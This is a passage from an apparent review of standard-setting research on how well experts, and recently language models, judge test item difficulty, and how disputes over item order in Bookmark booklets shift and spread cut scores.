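If experts are better at judging relative difficulty, they should do well when asked to rank items by difficulty. In *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014) had judges from different backgrounds rank mathematics items from the SAT, an American college admissions test, in sets of seven. They concluded that the judges were reasonably successful and that results varied little between judges or content areas. The median correlation between a judge's ranking and the students' results was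 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, found much lower correlations for six GCSE mathematics papers. In an earlier study by Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, experts had judged which item in each pair was harder, and a statistical model had combined their judgements into one scale of perceived difficulty. The correlations between that scale and the marks of more than 5,000 candidates per paper ranged from 0.26 to 0.57.

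As a benchmark for such figures, he used one randomly chosen candidate's marks as the only evidence of how hard each item was, and repeated this 100 times for each paper. On most papers, one candidate's marks predicted item difficulty about as well as the experts' combined judgments did. The marks of five candidates almost always predicted it better.

Benton also lists some earlier studies. In the oldest of these, from 1952, Lorge and Kruglov averaged four judges' rankings of 86 arithmetic items and got a correlation of 0.84. Curcin and colleagues (2009) asked experts to rank items from vocational multiple-choice tests in packs of four. The correlation was 0.34 for a test in administration and 0.18 for one in road haulage and passenger transport.

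The correlations vary widely partly because the tests differ. Adding a few single-digit sums to a GCSE paper would raise the correlation, because every expert would rank them easiest, but the experts would be no better at judging difficulty. Benton therefore prefers to measure how far predictions based on the experts' judgments are from the actual success rates. The typical error was 18.9 percentage points in the SAT study and 16.9 in the road haulage study, even though the road haulage study had a much lower correlation.

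For an ordered item booklet, though, the correlation is the more useful figure. An error of 17 percentage points has little effect on the order when success rates range from 5% to 95%, but a large effect when most lie between 40% and 60%. An expert could judge difficulty equally accurately on two tests and still dispute far more of the order on the test whose items are closer in difficulty.

### From a correlation to reversed pairs

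A correlation can be turned into the share of item pairs that a panelist would put the wrong way round. Take two items at random. Let T be the difference in their true difficulty and J the difference in their judged difficulty, each divided by its own standard deviation. Suppose judged and true difficulty are bivariate normal with correlation r, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud. Then

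J = r·T + √(1 − r²)·E

where E is an error independent of T and just as spread out. The panelist reverses the pair when T and J have opposite signs.

Now plot T on one axis and E on the other. The points scatter equally in all directions around the center. One line through the center marks where T changes sign, and another marks where J does. They cross at an angle whose cosine is r, and the reversed pairs lie in two opposite wedges between them. Each wedge covers arccos(r) of the full circle of 2π, so

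share of pairs reversed = arccos(r)/π = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

A panelist whose judgments have no correlation with true difficulty would reverse 50% of the pairs, the same as by tossing a coin for each. The share falls to 33% at a correlation of 0.5, 25% at 0.7 and 14% at 0.9. Even at 0.9, the panelist would reverse about 176 of the 1,225 pairs in a 50-item booklet. Here is the formula applied to the ranking studies.

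| Judgments | Correlation with results | Pairs reversed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lorge and Kruglov, arithmetic | 0.84 | 18% |
| Attali and colleagues, SAT mathematics | 0.79 | 21% |
| Benton, six GCSE mathematics papers | 0.26 to 0.57 | 31% to 42% |
| Curcin and colleagues, administration | 0.34 | 39% |
| Curcin and colleagues, road haulage and passenger transport | 0.18 | 44% |

These percentages are averages over all pairs, and most pairs in a booklet are many pages apart. Neighbors are much harder to tell apart, because the true difference between them is tiny while the panelist's error is as large as ever. If the true gap is d standard deviations of item difficulty, the chance of a reversal is

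Φ(−r·d/√(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the given value. The next table uses a 50-item booklet whose difficulties follow a bell curve, with each pair placed evenly on either side of the middle.

| Distance between the two items | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 page | 49% | 49% | 47% |
| 10 pages | 42% | 36% | 23% |
| 25 pages | 29% | 17% | 2% |
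| 40 pages | 15% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| All pairs in the booklet | 33% | 25% | 14% |

When a panelist objects to the order of two neighboring pages, her opinion is therefore almost no evidence about which item is harder, even if she is an unusually good judge. Her opinion about two items 25 pages apart is much stronger evidence.

In the New South Wales data, the first 25 items make 300 pairs, and the teachers' average ratings put about 50 of them, or about 17%, in the wrong order. (The count is approximate because the printed ratings are rounded.) The ratings correlate about 0.81 with the Rasch difficulties. The formula gives 20% for that correlation, so it slightly overstates the disorder here. The teachers did well, but their ratings were averaged across six people, and the items ranged from very easy to very hard.

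A quarter of those reversals involve a single question, item 16, which shows that a panel with a respectable overall correlation can still badly misjudge one question. Item 16 was the hardest of the 25, and MacCann and Stanley put the chance of success for a student at the cut score at 0.55. The teachers expected 0.90, which placed it 13th of the 25 in their ratings.

### Experts who agree and experts who don't

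Experts can agree closely with one another and still be wrong. *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* (Bejar, 1983) describes an attempt to train four test developers to judge the difficulty of items on a multiple-choice test of written English. They worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produced the test, and had between 3 and 20 years' experience with it and similar tests. In three three-hour sessions, they rated an item's difficulty, discussed it, rated it again and then saw the real figure. After the training, their combined ratings still correlated less than 0.50 with the results of about 2,000 students.

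Bejar then held four more sessions, each on particular kinds of writing error, and gave the experts the average difficulty of items testing each kind. In a final session they discussed and rated 100 new items. The reliability of their difficulty ratings, which measures how consistently they rated the same items, was 0.95 for the first 50 and 0.91 for the rest. But their accuracy remained well short of the 0.80 that Bejar thought necessary for their ratings to replace testing the items on students. He suspected that they agreed partly because they all used the same table of averages. Discussing each item before rating it would also have increased their agreement.

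If these four had sat on a Bookmark panel, they might have objected to the same pages, and a facilitator could easily have taken their agreement as a sign that the booklet was wrong.

A panel in Malawi had the opposite problem because its members barely agreed with each other. Taylor, Nhlema and colleagues (2018), in *Determining whether Community Health Workers are ‘Deployment Ready’ Using Standard Setting*, asked 12 people to rate 20 questions from a test for community health workers, who give basic screening and advice in their own communities. The choices were easy, moderate or challenging, and the panelists had no time to discuss their ratings. Their agreement was 0.074 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

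The panel also rated how important each question was, and Taylor and colleagues combined the two ratings into an expected score for each question. Across the 20 questions, these expected scores correlated at 0.13 with the actual scores of 129 trainees. This correlation tests the difficulty ratings imperfectly, because a question could get a high expected score just for being important. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the correlation is also wide, from about −0.33 to 0.54, so the panel may have been no worse than the experts who compared the GCSE items.

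Panelists who make independent errors should disagree with one another more than with the booklet. If two panelists' judgments each correlate 0.7 with true difficulty and their errors are unrelated, their judgments correlate 0.49 with each other (0.7 squared). Each panelist would reverse 25% of the booklet's item pairs, and the two would disagree with each other on about 34% of pairs.

### Where the errors come from

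Differences in local curriculum can't be the whole explanation. Impara and Plake asked teachers to estimate how their own students would do on their district's test, and the estimates were still not very accurate.

Panelists may also have to judge material they don't know well. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) studied the rule that panelists in an Angoff meeting must rate every item on the test. They point out that an item may seem artificially difficult to a panelist unfamiliar with its content, and conclude that the rule could lower passing scores. On a medical examination, for example, a heart specialist may have to rate questions on skin disease. In a Bookmark booklet, the same panelist would tend to think that the skin questions come too early.

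Familiarity can cause the reverse error, often called an expert blind spot. Someone who has used a rule for 20 years may no longer notice the step where learners go wrong, and may therefore think the item comes too late. This might explain the teachers' rating of item 16, though MacCann and Stanley don't say what made that question hard.

Another cause is that experts may judge an item by its topic when its difficulty comes from its wording or wrong options. Bejar sorted the items on the test he studied into 19 categories, such as errors of tense and dangling modifiers. Most of the categories had similar average difficulties, and items that tested the same error could still differ a good deal. On items that asked students to spot an error, the experts in his study predicted difficulty better than the category averages did, so they were responding to something beyond the topic. On items that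 asked students to choose the best version of a sentence, the averages did slightly better. After 21 hours of training, the experts still couldn't explain why one item was harder than another that tested the same point.

Some kinds of item seem easier to judge. *An Analysis of Test Writers' Expertise* (Enright and Bejar, 1989) found that experienced test writers were quite good at predicting the difficulty of analogy items, where vocabulary was one factor. An analogy has only a few words, so a test writer has less to overlook. In *Comparing Estimated and Real Item Difficulty Using Multi-Facet Rasch Analysis*, 12 experts judged a 12-item test modeled on Turkey's teacher certification exam. They estimated the moderately difficult items well but thought the medium-easy ones were easier than 1,165 students found them.

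### Language models as the judges

Researchers have recently used language models in place of experts to judge difficulty. The model reads an item and estimates how hard people will find it. Whether the model can answer the item itself is not counted in the result.

La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues, in *The “Easy Trap”* (2026), asked four systems to rate 32 arithmetic items and compared the ratings with the answers of 770 Indonesian undergraduates. The ratings' rank correlations with difficulty, as estimated by an IRT model, ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. The worst errors were on fractions. Only 34% of the students correctly divided 100 by ½, and a common wrong answer was 50, but the systems gave this item an average difficulty of 12 on a scale of 1 to 100. La Hadi and colleagues argue that the systems rated how early a topic comes in the curriculum and missed the misconceptions that students still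 have years later. A teacher could make the same mistake, but the study didn't test teachers.

The study also shows a limit on how closely any judge can be expected to match an IRT order. La Hadi and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways from the same students' answers: the share who got an item wrong, and the item's difficulty in an IRT model that lets discrimination vary. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91, so a panelist who ranked the items by their exact success rates would still have disagreed with the IRT order on about 13% of pairs.

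Medical questions were harder to rank. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested 12 models on 201 items from the licensing examination for American doctors and 158 from the one for physician assistants. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. Several models used only part of the scale, much as Angoff panelists do. GPT-5.6 Sol never placed a physician assistant item above the 58th percentile of difficulty, and its average rating was 12, while the correct average was about 50.

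Seven of the models also compared items in pairs, which gives another rough check on the formula. Gemma 4 had a rank correlation of 0.40 on the physician assistant items, so the formula predicts it would get about 64% of pairs right, and it got 63%. The close match may be partly luck, because the formula assumes random pairs, while Xiong and colleagues chose pairs to include both small and large gaps in difficulty.

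They then tried something close to Bejar's training. Claude Opus 5 read hundreds of items along with their actual difficulty and wrote a guide to what makes an item hard. In the guide, it largely dismissed question length and concentrated on misleading clues and plausible wrong options. One example is a question about which condition in a woman's history rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, in which the body can't get rid of copper, but her history also includes a blood clot and an ectopic pregnancy, which look like more familiar warning signs. The guide's explanations are only hypotheses, since nobody has rewritten the items to see whether their difficulty changes.

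With the guide, all 12 models used a wider variety of ratings, but the five commercial ones ranked the items slightly less accurately. Opus 5 fell from 0.443 to 0.436 on the doctors' items. A guide can therefore correct how a judge uses the scale without improving how it ranks the items.

Xiong and colleagues do cite one much better result. Razavi and Powers (2026) had a language model rate mathematics and reading items for young children on features that experts had helped to define, then used the ratings in a statistical model of difficulty. The statistical model's predictions correlated as high as 0.87 with the items' actual difficulty. Part of that success came from the statistical model itself, which estimated from students' results how much each feature matters.

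### The disorder to expect from judgment error

A correlation between 0.5 and 0.8 is a reasonable guess for a panelist who judges a school test without seeing the results. This range may be too high, because most figures for human experts come from the combined judgments of several people, whose errors partly cancel out. A panelist in this range would reverse between 250 and 410 of the 1,225 pairs of items in a 50-item booklet and put a typical item 9 to 15 pages from its correct place. That is probably further than a change of response probability would move it.

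Difficulty estimates from students' results are far more stable than these judgments. Benton gives the example of England, where the agency that writes primary school tests first tries every item on about 1,000 pupils. For the 2017 mathematics test, item difficulties in the trial correlated 0.976 with those in the real test. By the formula, 7% of item pairs would change order between the two, or about 86 pairs in a 50-item booklet. So when a large sample of examinees has taken the test, most of the mismatch between a panelist's order and the booklet's is probably the panelist's error.

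Ordinary judgment error alone would give every panelist hundreds of disagreements with the booklet, far more than panels report. In Alaska, only 15% of panelists said they disagreed with the order. The experts in these accuracy studies judged difficulty before they saw any correct order, whereas Bookmark panelists see the booklet's order from the start.

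## How disagreement about order moves and spreads cut scores

A panelist's disagreement with the item order changes the cut score only if it changes the page where she places her bookmark. She can disagree with the order of hundreds of item pairs and still place it where she would have in a booklet whose order she fully accepted.

### One disputed item

Take an invented booklet of ten items, with these locations in logits:

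| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | −1.6 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Six panelists are setting the same cut score. Three of them think item 5 is too hard for its place in the booklet. They stop there because they judge that the borderline examinee has less than a 0.67 chance of answering it correctly, so their cut score is the location of item 4 (−0.4). The other three read past item 5 and stop at item 8, so their cut score is the location of item 7 (0.5).

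The table compares them with six panelists who accept the order and differ only a little about how much a borderline examinee can do. The last row assumes that examinees' abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 logit.

| | Panel split over item 5 | Panel that accepts the order |
|---|---|---|
| Cut scores | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 |
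| Mean | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Examinees at or above the mean cut score | 48% | 31% |

Nobody on the split panel chose the cut score of 0.05 logits. An examinee at that level has at least a two-thirds chance of success on item 5, which half the panel thinks is too hard for her. Her chance is below two-thirds on items 6 and 7, which no panelist called too hard. The dispute over one page lowered the cut score by 0.45 logits and made the variance (the square of the standard deviation) about five times as large.

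The median offers less protection here than people might expect, because a single person can decide the result when a panel splits about evenly. Testing programs often use the median because one extreme panelist can't move it far. But if one of the three early stoppers moves to item 8, the median jumps from 0.05 to 0.5, while the mean rises only to 0.2.

### Disputes that change nothing

Suppose all six panelists think items 1 and 2 are in the wrong order. Both items are easy for the borderline examinee, so nobody stops at either and every cut score stays the same. If the panelists also think items 9 and 10 are in the wrong order, the cut scores still don't change, because anyone who stops at item 8 never has to decide about them.

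In many disputed pairs, both items are probably on the same side of the bookmark. This is true of about half of all pairs when the bookmark is in the middle of a 50-item booklet. It should be true of more than half of the pairs that panelists reverse, because the items in those pairs tend to be close together.

Even an item far from the cut score can move it if a panelist puts that item on the wrong side of her own standard. Item 2 is far from item 8, but a panelist who thinks item 2 is too hard for the borderline examinee will stop there and set a cut score of −1.6.

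An item that looks too easy for its place has much less effect. If item 10 looks easy, a panelist who stops at item 8 never reaches it. She would go past item 8 only if that item looked too easy, and then she would usually stop at item 9.

### Why early stops lower the cut score

This asymmetry tends to lower cut scores when panelists stop at the first item that seems too hard. Suppose a panelist must get past six items to reach her intended place, and each has a 10% chance of looking too hard to her even though the borderline examinee could do it. If these chances are independent, she gets past all six with a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%, so about 47% of such panelists would stop early. An 18-member panel that uses the median would have only about an even chance of reaching the intended place.

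Longer booklets make this worse. If panelists had the same 10% chance of stopping at each of 25 items, only 7% would get through them all. If the chance were 2%, 60% would.

A constant chance of a false stop is unrealistic, because few people misjudge the easiest pages and panelists can also stop too late. In a fuller calculation, every panelist in the ten-item example has the same standard, an ability of 0.7, so all should stop at item 8. Each panelist's impression of each item's location includes a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, judged and true locations correlate at about 0.8, which is a good result for a panelist judging a school test.

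If panelists stop at the first item that looks harder than their standard, about 71% stop before item 8, 17% stop at it and 12% go past it. The average cut score is about 0.07 instead of 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.57 even though all the panelists have the same standard in mind.

That is close to a worst case, because these imaginary panelists ignore the booklet's order completely. A panelist who trusts the order will take an item's early position as evidence that the item is easier than it looks. Facilitators can also tell panelists to read on past the first item that seems too hard.

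### Whether real cut scores come out low

Ferrara, Perie and Johnson write in *Matching the Judgmental Task with Standard Setting Panelist Expertise* that research and debate suggest Bookmark cut scores may be lower than panelists intend and lower than those from other methods. Panelists stopping early in the item booklet would have both effects.

*A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting* (Wyse, 2009) describes the 2005 pilot study for the NAEP mathematics test, which compared an Angoff procedure with Mapmark, a variant of the Bookmark method, over four rounds. The Mapmark cut scores were generally a little lower. Schulz suggested in 2006 that panelists might have placed their bookmarks too early because some items seemed out of order to them.

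Reckase offered another explanation that doesn't involve disagreement about order. In the ten-item booklet, a panelist who wants a cut score of 0.8 will pass item 7 (0.5) and stop at item 8 (0.9). The method then records 0.5, the location of the last item before her bookmark. Her recorded cut score is 0.3 logits lower than she wanted, even though she followed every instruction and accepted the order of the items.

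A gap between neighboring items can't lower a panelist's cut score by more than the width of the gap, but a false stop can lower it by any amount. Wyse treats gaps and inconsistent judgments as separate sources of bias that can also act together. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what each panelist intended, which a bookmark doesn't record. The slightly lower cut scores in the NAEP pilot are therefore weak evidence for early stops.

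Ferrara and colleagues describe item-descriptor matching, a later version of Maryland's 1993 procedure. Panelists still match each item separately to a performance level, so a panelist who thought item 5 too hard and items 6 and 7 within reach could record all three opinions. Where the matches alternate between two levels, the items form a "threshold region", and the cut score usually goes inside it.

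### How to measure the spread

The simplest measure of spread is the standard deviation of the panelists' cut scores, as in the example. But policymakers usually want to know how different the result would have been with another panel. Bookmark's developers estimate this from the small groups, which work separately through the first two rounds. They treat each group's Round 2 median as the result of a small replication of the whole exercise. In its simplest form, the standard error is the standard deviation of those medians divided by the square root of the number of groups.

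Lin reports that the average standard errors in the applications Lewis and colleagues listed in 1998 were typically 0.07 to 0.08 of the scale's standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, an error of that size in a cut score near the middle moves about 3% of examinees across the cut. That is a good result, and Lin takes it as support for the claim that the method finds the true standard, but concedes that nobody can be sure where the true cut score lies.

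These small standard errors don't show that panelists accepted the order. Suppose each of four six-person tables splits over item 5 exactly as in the example. Every table's median is 0.05, so the standard error is zero, even though half the panelists disagree with the other half by 0.9 logits. The estimate is also rough for any single panel, because it usually comes from only three or four groups. With four groups, if their medians are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard error runs from a little over half the estimate to nearly four times the estimate.

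Fitzpatrick (2017), in *Modeling Panelist Consistency in Bookmark Standard-Setting Studies*, modeled the variation within and between groups together. The resulting error estimates tended to be larger than the traditional ones, and in simulations the confidence intervals were more likely to contain the true cut score. Li and Wu (2022), in *Application of the Bookmark method*, used generalizability theory, which divides variation among its sources, to study how panelists and rounds affected the precision of cut scores on a Chinese mathematics test.

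Another approach turns bookmarks into ratings. Three bookmarks divide a booklet into four levels, so each panelist in effect rates every item from 1 to 4. *Evaluating Bookmark Judgments* (Engelhard, 2007) fits an extended Rasch model to such ratings. The model predicts each rating from the panelist's general severity, the item's judged difficulty, the round, and the boundaries between levels, which serve as the cut scores.

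Engelhard's example, with six panelists and five items, comes from a 2007 presentation by Ferdous and Plake. Their index of inconsistency between panelists was 36%, or 64% agreement. Engelhard's analysis of the same ratings gives 48% agreement, and he attributes the difference to leaving out item 1, on which everyone agreed. But adding one unanimous item to four with 48% agreement would give only about 58%, so the two calculations probably differ in some other way too. With so few ratings, neither figure is a good estimate of how much Bookmark panels usually disagree.

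Agreement percentages also ignore how far apart the items are. In the ten-item example, two randomly chosen members of the split panel would place an item on different sides of the cut score 18% of the time, compared with 9% on the panel that accepts the order. The split panel's disagreement rate is only twice as high, but its variance is five times as large.

Turning bookmarks into ratings doesn't reveal disputes about order either, because the ratings always rise through the booklet.

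### Whether disputes widen the spread

Lin writes that item disordinality may make panelists' cut scores vary more, especially when the disputed items are near the cut score. The ten-item example shows how this could happen, but Lin cites no measurement of this effect.

When all the panelists disagree with the booklet in the same way, the panel's cut score moves but their individual cut scores don't spread. If all six thought item 5 was too hard and stopped there, the standard deviation would be zero, and the cut score would be −0.4, even further from 0.5 than the split panel's 0.05.

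A direct test would have each panelist rank the items by difficulty before seeing the booklet, then check whether bookmarks were more scattered in panels whose rankings conflicted more. Published studies of this kind are hard to find. Most of the available evidence comes from comparisons with the Angoff method, which doesn't show panelists an ordered booklet.

In 2002, Buckendahl, Smith, Impara and Plake compared the two on a 69-item mathematics test for seventh graders. Twelve teachers used a version of the Angoff method in which they said whether a particular barely proficient student would get each item right. Eleven others placed bookmarks in a booklet ordered by the share of students who had answered each item correctly in a pilot. Both panels saw performance data and then made a second judgment. Lin reports these results:

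| | Angoff panel | Bookmark panel |
|---|---|---|
| Panelists | 12 | 11 |
| Mean cut score (items out of 69) | 33.42 | 35.64 |
| Standard deviation | 10.96 | 8.66 |

Lin interprets the lower standard deviation as better agreement among the Bookmark panelists, but the difference is small for panels of this size. If the two methods generally produced equally scattered cut scores that followed a bell curve, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear nearly half the time. Wyse also points out that the Bookmark panelists had no fixed response probability and could use their own rules for what counted as mastery. The study therefore used an unusual version of the method.

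*Comparison of the validity of bookmark and Angoff standard setting methods* (Yousefi Afrashteh, 2021) also found closer agreement among Bookmark panelists. Two panels of 12 specialists set cut scores on a 32-item test of laboratory skills.

These comparisons count against the idea that disputes about order make Bookmark cut scores more scattered than Angoff ones, but they don't show that the disputes have no effect. An ordered booklet gives every panelist the same information about difficulty, which should bring their cut scores closer together, and disputes could undo part of that gain. A standard deviation of 8.66 items is still large, since it puts teachers one standard deviation below and above the mean about 17 pages apart.

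The same study also complicates the argument about early stops, because its Bookmark cut score was about two items higher than its Angoff cut score. If false stops were common on the Bookmark panel, something else must have outweighed them, or the Angoff panel's errors must have lowered its cut score even more. A gap of two items could also easily be due to chance, given standard deviations of this size.

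### What later agreement means

Panelists may move their bookmarks closer together after the first discussion because they have compromised, so a facilitator can't conclude from this alone that they have settled their disputes about order.

Suppose the six panelists who split over item 5 see one another's bookmarks in Round 2 and discuss items 5 to 8. The three who stopped early then move their bookmarks forward one page to item 6, and the other three move theirs back one page to item 7. The cut scores are now 0.0 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is lower than the 0.22 of the panel that never had a dispute.

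The panelists haven't changed their minds about item 5, though. Three still think it is too hard for the borderline examinee, but their new cut score credits her with it. The other three still think she can do item 7, which their new cut score no longer credits her with. This is consistent with Skaggs and Tessema's finding that discussion left some disagreements about order unresolved, though that finding doesn't show how often panelists compromise in this way.

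Lin takes the steady spread in Round 3 as a sign that panelists have formed a stable view, but by then they have all seen the same impact data. Lin quotes Cizek's warning that discussion, information about others' judgments and impact data mainly pull the results of any method "toward what is", meaning current achievement. A panelist who learns that her group's cut score would fail 60% of students may move her bookmark for that reason, without reconsidering the order of the items.

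Cut scores don't always become more certain in later rounds. Engelhard (2008), in *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments*, studied 21 panelists who set cut scores for Michigan's third-grade mathematics test with a modified Bookmark procedure. Over three rounds, the standard errors of the two lower cut scores changed little, but that of the highest rose from 0.15 to 0.25, nearly tripling the error variance. The panelists may have drifted apart, but in a model like this, the error can also grow if fewer ratings fall near a boundary, as might happen when panelists move their last bookmark toward the end of the booklet.

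Discussion also reduces the independent evidence in a panel. The usual calculations assume that panelists don't influence one another, and Wyse notes that this is extremely hard to test, partly because nobody typically asks them. If the cut scores of six people at a table correlate at 0.5 after they have talked, their average is only about as precise as that of 1.7 independent panelists. The standard error based on group medians partly avoids this because the tables don't talk to one another before Round 2 ends. They do in Round 3, so close agreement among the final bookmarks is weaker evidence than the same agreement between tables in Round 2.

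## Whether panelists follow the order they are given

Panelists object to the booklet's order far less often than one would expect from their errors in judging difficulty. Most of them must therefore either change their minds when they see the booklet or keep their objections to themselves.

Panelists who don't object to the order may agree with it or may be deferring to it. A panelist agrees if she has compared the items and thinks they are in the right order. She defers if she accepts the order because the facilitator gave it to her, and would have accepted a different one just as readily. Deference can be sensible, since an order based on thousands of examinees is usually better than one expert's guess. But a panelist who defers adds no independent evidence that the order is right.

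The two are hard to separate with a survey, but an experimenter can give panelists an incorrect order or set of results and see whether they accept it.

### A shuffled booklet

In *Evaluating the Bookmark Standard Setting Method*, Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and Gerrow (2011) varied the item order for two panels setting a cut score for a licensing examination. One panel used a booklet with the items in random order and then a correctly ordered one, while the other used only the correctly ordered booklet. The judgments were strikingly similar, and Davis-Becker and colleagues questioned whether panelists were doing the task as intended.

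A panelist who follows the instruction to stop at the first item that is too hard should stop much earlier in a shuffled booklet than in an ordered one. Suppose the booklet has 50 items and the borderline examinee can do 30 of them. In the correct order, a panelist who judges every item accurately stops on page 31. In a random order, she gets past only one or two pages on average before she reaches an item that is too hard. If she still stops around page 31, she can't be following the instruction.

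The panelist might not be deferring to the order, though. If she saw that the booklet was jumbled, she could have counted the items she thought the borderline examinee could do and put her bookmark after that many pages. She would then reach page 31 in both booklets, even though she had judged every item on its content. Similar bookmarks are therefore good evidence that panelists weren't using the order as the method intends, but weaker evidence that they believed the order was correct.

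### Harder booklets and a stricter criterion

In a 2017 experiment, Clauser and colleagues varied the difficulty of the booklet used in the Bookmark task. A panelist with a fixed standard should place the bookmark further into an easy booklet than a hard one and arrive at the same cut score. Instead, the cut scores differed substantially and systematically with booklet difficulty.

The simplest explanation is that panelists have a rough idea of how far through a booklet the bookmark belongs. Suppose there are two 50-item booklets, and every item in the second is 0.5 logits harder than its counterpart in the first. A panelist who stops on page 31 in both sets a cut score 0.5 logits higher with the second booklet. If her cut score with the first is 0.5 logits, and abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then 31% of examinees pass under the first cut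 score and 16% under the second.

Another explanation is that panelists judge each item against the others in the booklet. After 30 hard pages, a middling item can look easy. A panelist who judges this way is reading the items closely, but her standard changes with what she has read. The experiment shows that bookmarks depend on the booklet as well as on the standard the panelist has in mind, but not whether she would have noticed two items in the wrong order.

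Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (2020), in *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, randomly assigned content experts to a response probability of 0.67 or 0.80. In a Rasch booklet, moving from 0.67 to 0.80 raises every item location by 0.68 logits without changing the page order. Panelists who have to be 80% sure of success should therefore stop at an earlier page, which should roughly offset the higher locations. The two cut scores would seldom match exactly, because there are gaps between items, but they should be close. Baldwin and colleagues found that they differed substantially.

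This experiment adds little evidence on whether panelists defer to the order they are given. If both groups had stopped on the same page, their cut scores would have been the full 0.68 logits apart, which would be strong reliance on position. But panelists may also struggle to picture the difference between a 67% and an 80% chance, and those who do could still have firm, well-founded opinions about which items are harder.

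### False results in Angoff panels

The Angoff method allows a cleaner test. Panelists rate every item before they see any results and can change their ratings afterwards, so a researcher can check whether each panelist's rating of each item changed.

Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, ran two experiments of this kind with a medical licensing examination. After their first ratings, panelists saw data on how examinees had done on each item, which were accurate for some items and false for others. Panelists substantially changed their ratings in both cases, though they should have resisted the false figures if they were checking the data against the items' content.

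*Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges* (Peabody, 2014) describes how the experimenters altered the item data. In the first study, they raised or lowered the expected success of borderline examinees on about half the items by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 standard deviations. These changes were fairly small in practice. In the second study, they replaced the results for half the items with results from other items, so the error could be small or large depending on which item the results came from.

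Even a careful panelist can fail to spot a false figure. In the road haulage study that Benton cites, experts' judgments typically missed the real success rate by about 17 percentage points. The table assumes that a panelist's errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, and shows how often a false figure would be closer to her own estimate than the true figure is.

| Error in the figure she sees | Chance that it is closer to her estimate than the truth |
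|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 38% |
| 30 percentage points | 19% |
| 60 percentage points | 4% |

So even a panelist who carefully compared each figure with her own opinion would often find the false one more believable when the error was 10 points, though she should nearly always be suspicious when it was 60.

In *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013) told three Angoff panels that some of the examinee performance data were wrong, but not which. These panelists used the data less than panelists in similar earlier studies. Even so, they seemed to change their ratings about as much when an item's data were wrong as when they were accurate.

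The warning seems to have made the panelists more skeptical of all the data without helping them find the errors. The comparison was with earlier studies, so part of the difference could have come from having different panelists. Still, a few words from a facilitator may change how far panelists follow the results, and this matters for the two readings because panelists who simply agreed with the data would have had little reason to use them less.

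### Figures turned upside down

Peabody could study much larger errors because of an accident. In an online Angoff exercise for a medical certification examination, physicians received reversed percentages. An item that 90% of barely qualified candidates should get right was labeled 10%, and one at 60% was labeled 40%.

Forty-six physicians rated 120 items. For each item, they answered the question and gave a first rating. They then saw the correct answer and the false figure, and gave a final rating. They worked alone and never discussed the items, so they could not sway one another.

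On average, the correlation between a physician's ratings and the false figures rose from −0.10 to 0.21, but individual physicians reacted very differently. Six finished with correlations between 0.65 and 0.94, which means they had largely copied figures that were the reverse of the truth. Three moved away from the figures, one didn't move, and the rest moved toward them by varying amounts.

Peabody's conclusion that the physicians other than those six ignored the figures almost entirely seems too strong. The other 40 still finished with an average correlation of about 0.12, and 36 of the 46 moved toward the false figures by at least 0.1. But he is right that most of them stayed close to their first ratings. They typically changed a rating by only about six points out of 100, even though the figures for the first two items were wrong by 86 and 60 points.

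The physicians changed their ratings by an average of 6.7 points on questions they had answered wrongly and 5.5 points on questions they had answered correctly. Peabody takes this as a sign that experts trust their own sense of difficulty when they know the answer. But the gap is small, and the physicians learned the correct answer at the same time as they saw the figure. Finding out that they had got a question wrong gave them a good reason to think it harder than they had, whatever the figure was.

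Peabody's reported correlations are also inconsistent. Each false figure is 100 minus the true one, so a physician's ratings should correlate equally strongly with both sets, but with opposite signs. Peabody's table gives average correlations before feedback of −0.10 for the false figures and −0.08 for the true ones, which can't both be right. The exercise also had no control group that received correct data. Seeing a false figure after every item may have affected even the physicians' first ratings of later items.

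The accident does suggest that deference has a limit. It suggests that most experts won't adopt results that flatly contradict their own judgments, though they may move part of the way toward them, and that a minority will adopt them almost completely. On a Bookmark panel of 18, a minority of the same proportion would be two or three people.

### What panelists think the data mean

Agreement also requires a panelist to understand what she is agreeing with. Baron, Sireci and Slater (2020), in *Evaluating Panelists' Understanding of Standard Setting Data*, surveyed eight panels of teachers at a Bookmark workshop for an alternate assessment, a test for students with disabilities who can't take the regular one. Many of the teachers understood the data they were shown, but others did not. Some, for example, read more into statistics about the panel's own judgments than those statistics represent.

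Baron and colleagues studied how well panelists understood data in general, so their survey doesn't show how many misread the item order. Still, a teacher could easily think the booklet orders items by how demanding they are, or by when schools should teach them, rather than by how examinees did. If she then ticks "agree" on an exit survey, she may be agreeing with one of those other orderings.

### Agreement or deference

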